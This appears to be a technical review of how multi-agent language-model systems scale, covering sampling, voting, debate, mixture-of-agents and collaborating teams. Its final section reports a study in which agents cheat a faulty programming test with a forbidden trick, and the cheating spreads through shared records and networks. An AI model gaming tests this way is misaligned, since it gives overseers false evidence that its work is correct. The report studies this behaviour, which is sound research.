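| Agents × samples | Candidates per round | GSM8K accuracy | AMC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
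| 3 × 2 | 6 | 0.8853 | 0.2369 |
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 0.8933 | 0.2852 |
| 3 × 4 | 12 | 0.8936 | 0.2811 |
| 3 × 5 | 15 | 0.8889 | 0.2690 |
| 2 × 3 | 6 | 0.8693 | 0.253 |
| 4 × 3 | 12 | 0.9037 | 0.3052 |

In the MAESTRO team's experiments, accuracy rose between two and three samples per agent, then levelled off and slipped. It also rose between two and four agents, and slipped slightly with more than four. The team says more samples stop helping because repeated samples from one agent soon become redundant, while the extra wrong candidates make selection harder. They advise adding agents first and taking at most three or four samples from each.

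Extra rounds followed a similar pattern, with accuracy peaking at about two rounds on GSM8K and three on AMC. The team's explanation is that the first message helps the agents focus on promising solutions, but later ones make their answers more alike and can spread an early mistake.

The AMC results are too noisy to support the advice on K. The paper doesn't state how many AMC problems it used, but every score in the table matches a whole number of correct answers out of 249, which fits the common set of 83 problems run three times. On that basis, the number of correct answers falls from 71 with three samples to 67 with five. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about ten answers if every problem is equally hard for the system, and about six if differences in difficulty account for 60 per cent of the variance. Even the larger change, a rise from 59 with two samples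 to 71 with three, could be partly luck.

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so its scores are more reliable. The same calculation gives a standard error of 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points for the difference between two scores. The 0.5-point drop between four and five samples could therefore easily be chance, but the 3.4-point gain between two and four agents probably isn't.

Four agents also produce twice as many candidates as two, so that gain could come from the larger pool rather than from the added agents. Rows with equal pool sizes allow a fairer comparison. On GSM8K, three agents beat two by 1.6 points with six candidates per round, and four beat three by 1.0 point with twelve. On AMC, using more agents gave four fewer correct answers with six candidates per round, but six more correct answers with twelve. Adding agents therefore looks modestly better than adding samples on GSM8K, while the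 AMC results are inconclusive.

It is unclear why adding agents should help, since they all share one model. In the first round, their prompts differ only in the number assigned to each agent ("Reasoning Agent #1", and so on), so candidates from two agents should be about as varied as two from the same agent. The agents can diverge in later rounds because each one sees its own earlier solutions. Spreading the candidates over more agents would then reduce the effect of any one agent's bad earlier solutions.

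The team's explanation for the decline at large K is plausible but untested, because the paper doesn't report coverage and identification for each K. Extra draws can't lower coverage in the first round, so if the decline is real, it must come from worse selection or from later rounds.

### How much information each split provides

The formula for the effective number of samples can be extended to pools of samples from several agents. The extension below is an original derivation, not a result from the papers discussed here.

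Suppose M equally accurate agents draw K candidates each. Score the candidates 1 or 0 as before, and let v be the variance of a score. Two candidates from the same agent have correlation a, and two from different agents have correlation b. The variance of the number of correct candidates is the sum of

- MK variances, each equal to v,
- MK(K − 1) covariances within agents, each equal to av,
- MK × K(M − 1) covariances between agents, each equal to bv.

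Dividing by (MK)² and setting the result equal to v/m, the variance for m independent draws, gives

m = MK / (1 + (K − 1)a + K(M − 1)b).

With n = MK candidates in total, the denominator can also be written as

1 + (n − 1)b + (K − 1)(a − b).

Only the last term depends on how the n candidates are split between agents. If a = b, the split makes no difference. If a is larger than b, as it usually is for different models, fewer samples per agent give a higher effective number.

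The table applies the formula to twelve candidates. The first column of results uses invented correlations, and the others use the measured correlations from the previous section. Each heading gives a, then b.

| Agents × samples | Invented (0.5, 0.3) | Chen (0.80, 0.42) | *LLMs as a Jury* (0.68, 0.47) | Fortuna and Bertalanič (0.91, 0.59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 12 | 1.85 | 1.22 | 1.42 | 1.09 |
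| 3 × 4 | 2.45 | 1.78 | 1.76 | 1.42 |
| 12 × 1 | 2.79 | 2.14 | 1.94 | 1.60 |

In every column, going from one agent to three brings more than half the benefit of having twelve. Extra samples can't make up for having few agents, because the effective number for M agents approaches M/(a + (M − 1)b) as K grows. In the invented example, this limit is 2.73 for three agents, so even unlimited samples from three agents give a slightly lower effective number than one sample from each of twelve.

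Other measurements fall in a similar range. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between repeated ratings by the same model, so ten ratings were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five different models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations, which implies that b is about 0.52.

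This formula, like the simpler one, describes only the precision of an average. The choice between adding agents and adding samples can matter much more for coverage and for votes.

### How different agents change coverage and voting

Suppose agent A solves half the problems in a set with probability 0.5 per attempt and never solves the others, while agent B solves only the others, also with probability 0.5 per attempt. Six candidates from A give a coverage of 0.49, and more candidates from A cannot raise it above 0.50. Three candidates from each agent give a coverage of 0.875.

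If B is just a weaker version of A, replacing some of A's candidates with B's lowers coverage. For example, if A solves every problem with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.2, six candidates from A give a coverage of 0.98, while three from each give 0.94.

Combining different agents can also correct a mistaken vote. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 15, and agents A and B each give it in 40 per cent of their attempts. A answers 12 in 45 per cent of its attempts, B answers 18 in 45 per cent, and both spread their remaining attempts over many other answers. If we take many samples from either agent alone, the vote returns a wrong answer. If we take half the samples from each agent, 15 still gets 40 per cent of the votes, but 12 and 18 get only 22.5 per cent each, so 15 wins.

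Here the system needs both different agents and enough samples from each. With one sample per agent, both answer 15 only 16 per cent of the time. But if A and B have the same most common wrong answer, mixing them doesn't help.

### When "more agents" means more samples

Some reported gains from adding agents come from drawing more samples from a single agent. In *More Agents Is All You Need*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked one model the same question up to 40 times and took a vote. They called each sample an agent, but in this report's terms they had one agent with K up to 40.

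Voting let smaller models beat or come close to larger ones on GSM8K. Llama-2-13B improved from 35 to 59 per cent, passing the 54 per cent that Llama-2-70B scored with one attempt. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved from 73 to 85 per cent, close to GPT-4's single-attempt score of 88. These models are now old, but the experiment is still useful evidence about repeated sampling.

The paper also tested how difficulty affects the gain. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to multiply pairs of random integers, add the products and say which of several intervals contained the result. As the maximum size of the integers increased from 10 to 400, the gain from 40 samples first rose and then fell, as the theory of voting predicts.

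On problems with several steps, voting on the result of each step before starting the next worked better than voting only on the final answer. Without a vote at each step, an early mistake affects everything that follows.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes that independent calls ending in a vote count as more samples, even if they use different models. Under this definition, a system has more agents only if one call can read another's output. When calls can't read each other's output, the useful distinction is whether they come from one policy or several.

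### Two different agents against sixteen identical ones

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of identical agents with teams of different agents. The experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on seven benchmarks of mathematics, logic, common sense and medical knowledge. Teams had 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 agents, and each agent contributed one answer to a majority vote. Agents could differ in their model, in their persona (a prompt such as "You are a careful logician") or in both.

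| How agents differ | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Accuracy with that number | Best accuracy at any team size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 16 | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| Persona | 8 | 65.4% | 66.0% |
| Model | 4 | 67.3% | 71.5% |
| Model and persona | 2 | 67.7% | 76.9% |

The paper's main result is that two different agents can match or beat sixteen identical ones. But voting can't make two agents more accurate than they are individually, because the vote returns their shared answer when they agree and is tied when they disagree. If ties are broken at random, expected accuracy is exactly the average of the two agents' accuracies, however different their errors are. The result therefore suggests that these two agents were individually better than the average identical agent. Unreadable answers could be an exception, because when one agent's answer can't be read, the other's can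 be used.

The larger teams give better evidence that diversity helps, because their votes can correct mistakes. Using different models raised the best accuracy by about six percentage points. Adding different personas raised it by another five, but personas added only half a point when all the agents used the same model.

Even these gains may overstate the benefit of mixing models, because the scores for identical agents are averages over the three models, and an operator could instead use only the best one. For that comparison, the table shows accuracy with sixteen votes on Formal Logic, a set of 126 questions.

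| Models | Same prompt | Different personas |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B only | 44.4% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B only | 42.9% | 54.8% |
| Mistral-7B only | 42.1% | 41.3% |
| All three mixed | 50.0% | 54.0% |

The mixture beat the best single model by seven questions when the agents had the same prompt, but did no better than Llama alone when they had different personas. At the other team sizes, the mixture with personas ranged from two questions behind the best single model to five ahead. The paper also reports a 14-point lead over the best single model, but for agents that debate rather than vote.

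The paper's results for GPT-5-mini are harder to trust. Without personas, it scored between 0 and 6 per cent on Formal Logic, far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. The most likely cause seems to be a fault in the output format or in how the program read the answers. The 39-point average gain from personas is therefore weak evidence that diversity helps.

Yang, Qu and colleagues also propose a measure of diversity that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They use an embedding model to calculate how many independent directions the responses span. The result is 1 if all the responses point the same way and n if n responses are completely unrelated. On the ARC science questions, the measure rose from 1.20 for identical agents to 1.52 for agents with different models and personas, while voting accuracy rose from 81.3 to 87.5 per cent.

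Variety among correct responses predicted accuracy better than variety overall. This may be partly circular, because a more accurate team has more correct responses, which can vary more. An operator also can't separate correct responses from wrong ones without an answer key.

All these teams eventually stopped gaining much from extra agents. The paper suggests about four identical agents or eight different ones. *EMS* (2026) found that increasing the pool of available agents from nine to thirteen raised accuracy on GPQA by 1.52 per cent and token use by 29.9 per cent.

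### When a weaker agent makes the pool worse

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) made an influential case for mixing models. In its method, several models answer a request, and other models read all the answers and write improved ones. A system built only from open models scored 65.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, and GPT-4o scored 57.5 per cent. The score is the share of comparisons, adjusted for answer length, in which a GPT-4 judge prefers the system's answer to a reference answer.

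Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether the gain came from using different models. They replaced one answer from each of six models with six answers from the strongest of them, WizardLM-2-8x22B, and kept the same model to combine the answers. The score rose from 59.1 to 65.7 per cent.

The six models differed greatly in quality. WizardLM scored 53.1 per cent on its own, the weakest model scored 25.4, and the average was 37.3. Combining their answers still beat using WizardLM alone, but six samples from WizardLM gave the combining model better answers to work with.

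The team then tested three smaller models, each strongest in one subject. They tried thirteen mixtures of six answers on general knowledge, code reasoning and mathematics, with the same model combining the answers each time. Six samples from the best model for the subject beat every mixture:

| Test | Best mixture | Six samples from the best model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.9% | 69.0% |
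| CRUX (code reasoning) | 47.0% | 50.8% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 67.6% | 68.4% |

This comparison requires knowing which model is best for each subject. When the system had to use the same models for all three subjects, the best mixture averaged 60.0 per cent, while six samples from the best single model averaged 59.7 per cent. Mixing can therefore be a reasonable precaution when an operator doesn't know which model suits a problem, although the advantage here was tiny.

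Li, Lin and colleagues also measured quality and diversity across about 70 mixtures per test. With diversity held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in quality raised the score by 2.6 to 4.7 points. With quality held constant, the same increase in diversity raised it by 1.4 to 2.8 points. Replacing a good model's sample with a different model's answer is therefore a bad choice if it lowers quality by much.

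Combining models of equal quality gave mixed results. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B each scored about 66 per cent alone. Combining six Llama samples gave 71.3 per cent, six Qwen samples gave 69.0, and three of each gave 70.7. In another test, the system combined 30 Qwen samples, then added answers from a second model. Adding Llama raised accuracy by about 2 per cent, while adding a model that scored about five points lower than Qwen reduced it by more than 1.5 per cent.

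These systems write a new answer, but the quality of the agents matters for voting too. Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions with independent errors, and the best is right 90 per cent of the time. If the other two are each right 80 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right 92.8 per cent of the time. If they are each right only 70 per cent of the time, the majority vote is right 86.8 per cent of the time, which is worse than using the best agent alone.

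The break-even point is 75 per cent. In general, if the best agent has accuracy p and the others both have accuracy x, the vote beats the best agent when

(x / (1 − x))² > p / (1 − p).

If the best agent is right 90 per cent of the time, its odds of being right are 9 to 1, so the others need odds better than 3 to 1, or accuracy above 75 per cent. If the two weaker agents tend to make the same mistakes, they must be even more accurate, because they will more often outvote the best agent when it is right.

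Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, tested a team of three models on reading official hazard statements for chemicals. Each model processed the same pages for nine substances, ten times per substance. GPT-5-mini made no errors in 90 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 87, and the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30 of 90. A vote among the three on each hazard statement failed in one run of 90. The vote protected well against the weaker models' errors but couldn't improve on GPT-5-mini. Nine substances are too few to show whether the vote or GPT-5-mini would be more reliable in general use.

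Software that counts votes or matches answers can also fail. If it fails 5 per cent of the time, the team fails at least 5 per cent of the time, however many agents vote. Tunctürk and colleagues estimate that this would largely cancel the team's advantage over its middle model.

Whether combining different models helps also depends on the selector. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) compared teams of different models with a single-model baseline on 42 tasks. Under a vote, the diverse team won 49.6 per cent of comparisons, so it was no better than the baseline. When a model wrote a new answer from the team's responses, the team won only 17.9 per cent, although earlier work had found gains with this method. When a judge chose the answer, the diverse team did better than a team of identical models on 38 tasks and tied on the other four. Using the judge to choose among samples from one model gave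 almost no improvement, because the samples were too similar.

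## What changes when agents read each other's answers?

Agents that read each other's answers can correct mistakes and pass on discoveries, but they can also lead each other into the same error. On questions with no outside check, discussion has mostly done no better than a vote on the agents' initial answers. On tasks where a program scores every attempt, small teams that share their results have usually beaten the same number of agents working alone.

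### What discussion does to the pool

In the most common procedure, called debate, several agents answer a question separately, read each other's answers and reasoning, and answer again. After one or more such rounds, the system takes a vote. The new answers depend on the old ones, so the final answers are no longer independent draws.

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. If they answer independently, coverage is 0.99 and a majority vote is right 68 per cent of the time, so identification is about 0.69. If they instead talk and all adopt the answer of one agent picked at random, each agent is still right 60 per cent of the time, but the vote's accuracy falls to 60 per cent. Coverage also falls to 0.60, while identification rises to 1 because only one answer is left to choose from. A system can avoid the loss of coverage by keeping the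 agents' original answers in the pool.

Agents don't copy at random, of course. In his *PACE* framework for judging such systems, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi describes a round of discussion with two probabilities. A wrong agent becomes right with probability r, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability d. If a share p of agents is right before the round, the expected share afterwards is

p + (1 − p)r − pd.

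The round lowers accuracy when the losses, pd, exceed the gains, (1 − p)r. That happens when

p > r / (r + d).

If a wrong agent has a 0.2 chance of being corrected in each round (r) and a right agent has a 0.1 chance of being misled (d), the threshold is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. Agents that start with an accuracy of 0.80 fall to 0.76 after one round, because discussion corrects 4 per cent of all agents and misleads 8 per cent. Agents that start at 0.50 rise to 0.55. After three rounds, the two groups have moved closer to the threshold, at 0.71 and 0.61. Discussion can therefore make accurate agents less accurate, even when a wrong agent is twice as likely to be corrected as a right one is to be misled.

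The formula describes the average agent, so the vote can get worse while p stays the same, as in the copying example. It also treats r and d as constants, although they depend on the other agents' answers. A wrong agent among four right ones has a good chance of being corrected, but when most agents are wrong, the few right ones are more likely to switch to a wrong answer.

### Choosing a fair baseline

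Five agents that answer once and then revise twice make fifteen calls to a model. Comparing their result with one answer from one agent doesn't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of the extra calls, including the benefit of a plain vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed the published results of nine studies to see how much this matters. In 123 comparisons, a communicating system beat a single pass and could also be compared with a baseline that drew several samples without communication. The advantage disappeared against that baseline in 53 of the 123.

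Only 15 of those 53 advantages were initially larger than chance would easily produce. The nine studies are also not a random sample of the literature, since six set out to test claims about multi-agent systems sceptically. The audit shows that the choice of baseline often decides the result, but it can't show how often discussion helps in general.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) cleanly compares debate with voting. Five copies of a small model answered each question and then debated, and the baseline was a vote on their first answers. Both methods use the same first answers, so everything after them in the debate is extra computation. The comparison covers two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on seven benchmarks each. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with the two mathematics benchmarks separated from the others.

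| Comparisons | Single run | Vote of five | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 67.0 | 74.7 | 71.5 |
| Arithmetic and grade-school problems (4) | 78.9 | 92.3 | 81.5 |
| The other benchmarks (10) | 62.3 | 67.6 | 67.5 |

Debate scores 4.5 points higher than a single run but about three points lower than voting. Nearly all of the gap between debate and voting comes from the four mathematics comparisons. On the others, which include medicine, formal logic and common sense, the two methods are equal on average. One likely reason is that voting works well in mathematics because wrong answers are scattered, and discussion makes agents converge on the same wrong answers. Qwen's average over the seven benchmarks fell from 73.8 per cent with two rounds of discussion to 71.1 with three and 70.5 with five.

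Choi and colleagues explain the result by modelling each agent's belief as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. An agent answers by drawing a ball at random, and when it reads a peer's answer, it adds a ball of that colour. Suppose every urn holds ten balls, six of them for the correct answer. A peer gives the correct answer with probability 0.6, which raises the share of correct balls to 7/11, and a wrong one with probability 0.4, which lowers it to 6/11. The expected share is (0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 6)/11 = 0.6, unchanged, so the agents' average accuracy is not expected to change however long they exchange answers.

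The model favours this result by assuming that agents count answers without examining the reasoning behind them. They therefore can't notice when a peer's argument is better than their own. But in the experiments, the five agents' average accuracy stayed roughly level from round to round, as the model predicts.

To test the effect of a bias towards correct answers, the team tried a version in which an agent that reaches the correct answer never changes it. Qwen's accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50.0 to 68.3 per cent. That version needs the answer key, so the team also tried two practical substitutes that use the majority's answer instead. Both improved on ordinary debate but averaged about 76 per cent over the seven benchmarks, slightly below the plain vote at 76.9 per cent.

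### What agents can learn from each other

If all the agents receive only the same question, their messages contain no new evidence. The messages depend only on the question and on random draws made during sampling, which are unrelated to which answer is correct. A perfect reasoner who had read the question would therefore learn nothing more about the correct answer from the discussion. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves this with the data processing inequality, a standard result from information theory that processing data cannot add information about its source.

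Discussion can still help because language models reason imperfectly, and a model may recognise a good argument that it failed to find. It helps by applying more computation to the same evidence. Drawing more samples also does this, and the proof doesn't show which is better.

Agents have information to exchange when each holds different evidence. Suppose three agents each see one random bit, 0 or 1, and the question is whether the sum is odd. One agent can only guess, and sampling it more times would never raise its accuracy above 50 per cent. Two agents that pool their bits can still only guess, but all three together know the answer for certain.

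Agents with different evidence won't necessarily share it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by adapting the hidden profile, a task from research on human groups. Five agents choose among four candidates. All of them see four facts that favour a wrong candidate, and each also sees two of six further facts that favour the right one. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on 200 such problems.

| Method | Correct |
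|---|---|
| One agent that sees all the facts | 92.5% |
| Discussion in which peers' messages come from other problems | 24.8% |
| Discussion | 18.2% |
| Vote of five agents without discussion | 7.7% |
| Vote of 30 answers without discussion | 1.0% |

Discussion did better than voting, which mostly returned the candidate favoured by the shared facts. But random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time, and agents did better when they read messages about other problems than when they read real ones. The transcripts suggest two reasons. In 94 per cent of the problems, at least one agent left out at least one of its two private facts. And when an agent and its four peers had all named the same wrong candidate, the real messages mainly confirmed the mistake. The agent changed its mind 4 per cent of the time after reading them, compared with 63 per cent after reading irrelevant messages.

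These results come from one small model, and a stronger one might share and combine the facts better. A simpler solution, where possible, is to give all the evidence to one agent, as in the first row of the table.

### Does the content of the messages matter?

When agents revise their answers after a discussion, some of the improvement may come from answering a second time. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) separated this effect from the effect of reading peers' answers. Teams of up to 30 copies of a model answered each question, revised twice and then voted. In the debate condition, agents read their peers' real answers. In the self-correction condition, each agent read its own previous answer, presented as if a peer had written it. In the noise condition, agents read answers to other questions.

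The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of four-option questions, MMLU-Hard and GPQA Diamond, and on GSM-Hard, whose problems have numerical answers. The table shows the results for teams of 30 after the last round. The last two columns give the share of all questions on which the whole team agreed and the share on which it agreed on a wrong answer.

| Questions | Messages | Distinct answers | Unanimous | Unanimous and wrong |
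|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | Real | 1.12 | 80% | 30% |
| MMLU-Hard | Own answer | 1.21 | 69% | 24% |
| MMLU-Hard | Irrelevant | 1.37 | 48% | 14% |
| GSM-Hard | Real | 1.79 | 47% | 26% |
| GSM-Hard | Own answer | 6.10 | 12% | 3% |
| GSM-Hard | Irrelevant | 6.44 | 11% | 2% |
| GPQA Diamond | Real | 1.15 | 76% | 48% |
| GPQA Diamond | Own answer | 1.29 | 57% | 35% |
| GPQA Diamond | Irrelevant | 1.76 | 24% | 11% |

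The number of distinct answers is 2^H, where H is the entropy of the team's answers in bits:

H = −(sum over answers of s × log₂ s),

and s is the share of agents that give each answer. If 15 agents say A and 15 say B, the result is 2. If 29 say A and one says B, it is 1.16. So thirty debating agents usually end up with one answer and perhaps a single dissenter.

The measure counts variety regardless of correctness. Thirty agents that all give the right answer score 1, the same as thirty that all give the same wrong one. On GSM-Hard, teams that reread their own answers had about six distinct answers, but their votes were right only 28 per cent of the time, so most of that variety consisted of different wrong numbers. The effective number of samples based on correctness depends instead on whether agents are right or wrong together, and by that measure all three conditions on GSM-Hard were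 highly redundant.

Debate caused only part of the agreement. On MMLU-Hard, the 30 copies agreed almost completely before reading each other's answers, partly because the study used a low temperature of 0.4. Reading peers' answers had the clearest effect on GSM-Hard, where debate cut the number of distinct answers by more than two-thirds compared with self-correction.

Despite this difference, the votes were about equally accurate. Debate and self-correction scored 57.9 and 58.7 per cent respectively on MMLU-Hard, 26.4 and 28.2 on GSM-Hard, and 31.8 and 31.3 on GPQA Diamond. Revising had raised accuracy on GSM-Hard from about 10 per cent, but agents that saw only their own earlier answers gained as much as those that saw their peers'.

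The changes in individual agents' answers on GSM-Hard give a rough estimate of the threshold for p. In teams of ten, about 8.8 per cent of agents went from wrong to right and 0.5 per cent from right to wrong. These percentages overstate the tendency towards the truth, because about nine-tenths of the agents were wrong to start with. Dividing by the number in each group gives r ≈ 0.10 and d ≈ 0.05, which puts the threshold at about two-thirds. At those rates, the same discussion would make agents that start out 80 per cent accurate less accurate.

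Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured the accuracy of debate when agents read irrelevant messages. Five copies of Llama-3.1-8B debated 250 questions from MMLU-Pro and answered 56.7 per cent correctly. When the messages came from other questions, they answered 55.0 per cent correctly, a difference well within chance. A vote of sixteen independent samples scored 58.1 per cent and used fewer tokens than either form of debate.

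Discussion does make agreement a weaker sign that an answer is correct. In the same test, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4 per cent of questions after debate, compared with 2.4 per cent for five independent samples. On GSM-Hard, a unanimous team of 30 was right about three-quarters of the time after self-correction but less than half the time after debate. An operator who uses unanimity to gauge confidence should therefore measure it before the agents talk.

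Mixing models increased the variety of answers only slightly. Teams of 30 drawn equally from Qwen, Llama and Ministral models ended their debates with 1.34 distinct answers on MMLU-Hard and 2.25 on GSM-Hard, compared with 1.12 and 1.79 for Qwen alone.

### Teams that can test their ideas

The evidence that discussion helps is much stronger when agents can measure whether an idea works. Suppose an agent adopts a peer's solution only if that solution scores higher than the agent's own on a reliable test. The chance d of being misled is then close to zero, so the threshold r/(r + d) is close to 1 and a round of discussion almost never hurts. The proof about shared evidence also no longer applies, because agents that start with the same task but run different experiments soon have different results to exchange.

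Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested this on twelve long tasks, including writing faster code for graphics processors, formal proofs and a browser exploit. Each agent worked for 12 hours and could call a scorer at any time. Team members used a shared forum to post what they had tried and how it scored, and nobody assigned them work. A team's result was the best verified submission by any member.

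One experiment ran 100 copies of the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.8-27B, either alone or in ten teams of ten. The best team beat the best lone agent on 10 of the 12 tasks. The average advantage was 27 per cent. On the task of formalising Carleson's theorem, a hard result in analysis, the best lone agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8. Comparing one team of ten with ten lone agents isolates the benefit of sharing more directly. On the machine-learning task Graph Node Classification, a team of ten scored 79.0 on average, while the best of ten lone agents scored 69.1. Teams also scored higher in this comparison on most of the tasks.

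Ten teams of ten agents beat a single team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues compared them, and a team of 64 also beat the team of 100 on every task. The forum posts suggest that copying was one cause. Within ten minutes of one agent finding a new best solution, six out of eight teammates had submitted the same one. Copying spreads a good idea quickly, but it can also end the search for alternatives.

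A simple formula describes the trade-off. Suppose the score of a team of k agents follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A budget of B agents buys B/k teams, and the expected score of the best one is roughly

μ + σ√(2 ln(B/k)).

The first term is a typical team's score, and the second is the gain from running several teams and keeping the best result. Lone agents (k = 1) get the most draws, but each has a low mean. One big team (k = B) gets a single draw, so the second term is zero (ln 1 = 0) and the expected score is the team's mean.

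On Graph Node Classification, lone agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5. With B = 100, the formula gives 52.1 + 11.8 × 3.03 = 87.9 for lone agents and 79.0 + 8.5 × 2.15 = 97.2 for teams. The formula's square root overstates the gain from small numbers of draws. The exact factors for a normal distribution are 2.51 for 100 draws and 1.54 for ten, which give 81.7 for lone agents and 92.1 for teams, a 12.7 per cent advantage for teams. Teams gain 16.5 points less from repeated draws because they have fewer draws and their scores vary less, but their mean is 26.9 points higher. The measured advantage was 17.0 per cent.

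The next table compares the exact version with the measurements on five of the tasks. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Task | One agent | Team of ten | Predicted advantage | Measured advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph Node Classification | 52.1 (11.8) | 79.0 (8.5) | +12.7% | +17.0% |
| Carleson Formalization | 3.5 (4.5) | 23.2 (15.7) | +222.7% | +187.7% |
| Kimi-Linear Decode | 0.724 (0.712) | 1.334 (0.646) | −7.2% | −7.9% |
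| KDA Chunk Forward | 7.27 (3.27) | 13.12 (1.61) | +0.8% | +39.8% |
| Ad Placement Optimization | 62.0 (17.9) | 74.3 (1.8) | −28.0% | +0.7% |

The formula correctly predicted whether teams or lone agents would win on nine of the twelve tasks. It fails when scores are far from normally distributed. On Ad Placement Optimization, many lone agents failed badly, which made the standard deviation large without making very high scores more likely. The formula therefore predicts that the best of 100 agents will score about 107, though the maximum score is 100.

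The results at 100 agents rest on few runs. Each task had only ten or eleven teams of ten, so the best of ten teams is close to a single observation. The comparison at 50 agents is steadier because it averages over many ways of choosing five of these teams. Teams won that comparison on 11 of the 12 tasks. The largest teams ran only one to five times at each size. In teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index showed only the newest and unread posts, so part of their poor performance may come from the forum's design.

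A team's performance also depends on how its agents communicate. Teams did worse than lone agents on all three tasks shown when a manager agent assigned the work and collected the reports, and the other agents couldn't read each other's messages. These workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of each other's discoveries only through it.

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) found similar gains on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. Teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents shared a log of findings. Three agents that communicated solved 4.6 per cent of games, about as many as 13 separate agents, and five solved 8.0 per cent, about as many as 33. Two of the 25 games accounted for about four-fifths of the five-agent teams' successes. On one of these two, all 64 attempts by single agents failed, while teams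 of five succeeded 65 per cent of the time.

Sharing puts agents at a disadvantage at first, because they spend effort writing and reading messages. When Park and colleagues gave each of five agents only a fifth of the usual number of moves, the team did worse than one agent with the full number. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where agents get little reliable feedback on partial progress, two agents that communicated did no better than two separate attempts.

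### When the task doesn't divide

Agents can also divide a task among themselves, and the benefit depends on whether the parts of the task can be done separately. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. Each team had the same total number of steps as the single agent, so each team member had fewer.

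The results ranged from a gain of 80.8 per cent to a loss of 70.0 per cent relative to the single agent. The gain came on financial analysis, where average accuracy rose from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent when a coordinator directed the team. The team's members could examine company filings and news at the same time. The loss came on planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where accuracy fell from 56.8 to 17.0 per cent. Crafting an object takes a few steps in a fixed order, and teams used up their steps by having separate agents look up the recipe and check the supplies.

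Much of the financial gain did not require agents to read each other's work. Teams whose members never communicated did 57 per cent better than a single agent, about 70 per cent of the improvement the coordinated team achieved. The large loss in Minecraft also came from such a team, but the system joined the members' outputs without comparing them or counting votes, so the loss is not evidence against voting.

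Kim and colleagues report that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent is right more than about 45 per cent of the time. This resembles the condition on p in that accurate agents have less to gain. But the threshold comes from a statistical fit that explains only about 37 per cent of the variation between configurations in held-out data. One exception is a set of office tasks on which a single agent was right 62.9 per cent of the time and a team that discussed its work reached 66.4 per cent.

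The study also reports that teams without communication amplify errors 17.2 times, and teams with a coordinator 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on logs of what the agents did. The rate of wrong final results was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

### When a bad solution passes the test

When agents share whatever scores well and the verifier is imperfect, one agent may find a wrong solution that passes and show the others how to do the same. A single discovery can therefore raise f, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, for the whole team, so f is no longer a fixed property of the model and the test.

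In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and an agent could pass it only by using a trick that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could still submit correct code or report the fault. When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

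The instructions also had a large effect. When they said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, a single agent cheated in 30 of 68 cases without having seen any example. Team agents with an empty record and no such sentence in their instructions cheated in 4 of 68. Results also differed by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

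Agents can learn to cheat even from a rejected submission, because its code still shows how to pass the test. In one experiment, a model reviewed the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected. Removing such code from the record, instead of only labelling it, might prevent this, though Vaid did not test that.

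Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw six neighbours' work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Dividing agents into separate teams would stop a trick from reaching everyone, but a system that keeps the highest-scoring team would still pick the team that cheated if the trick scores highest.

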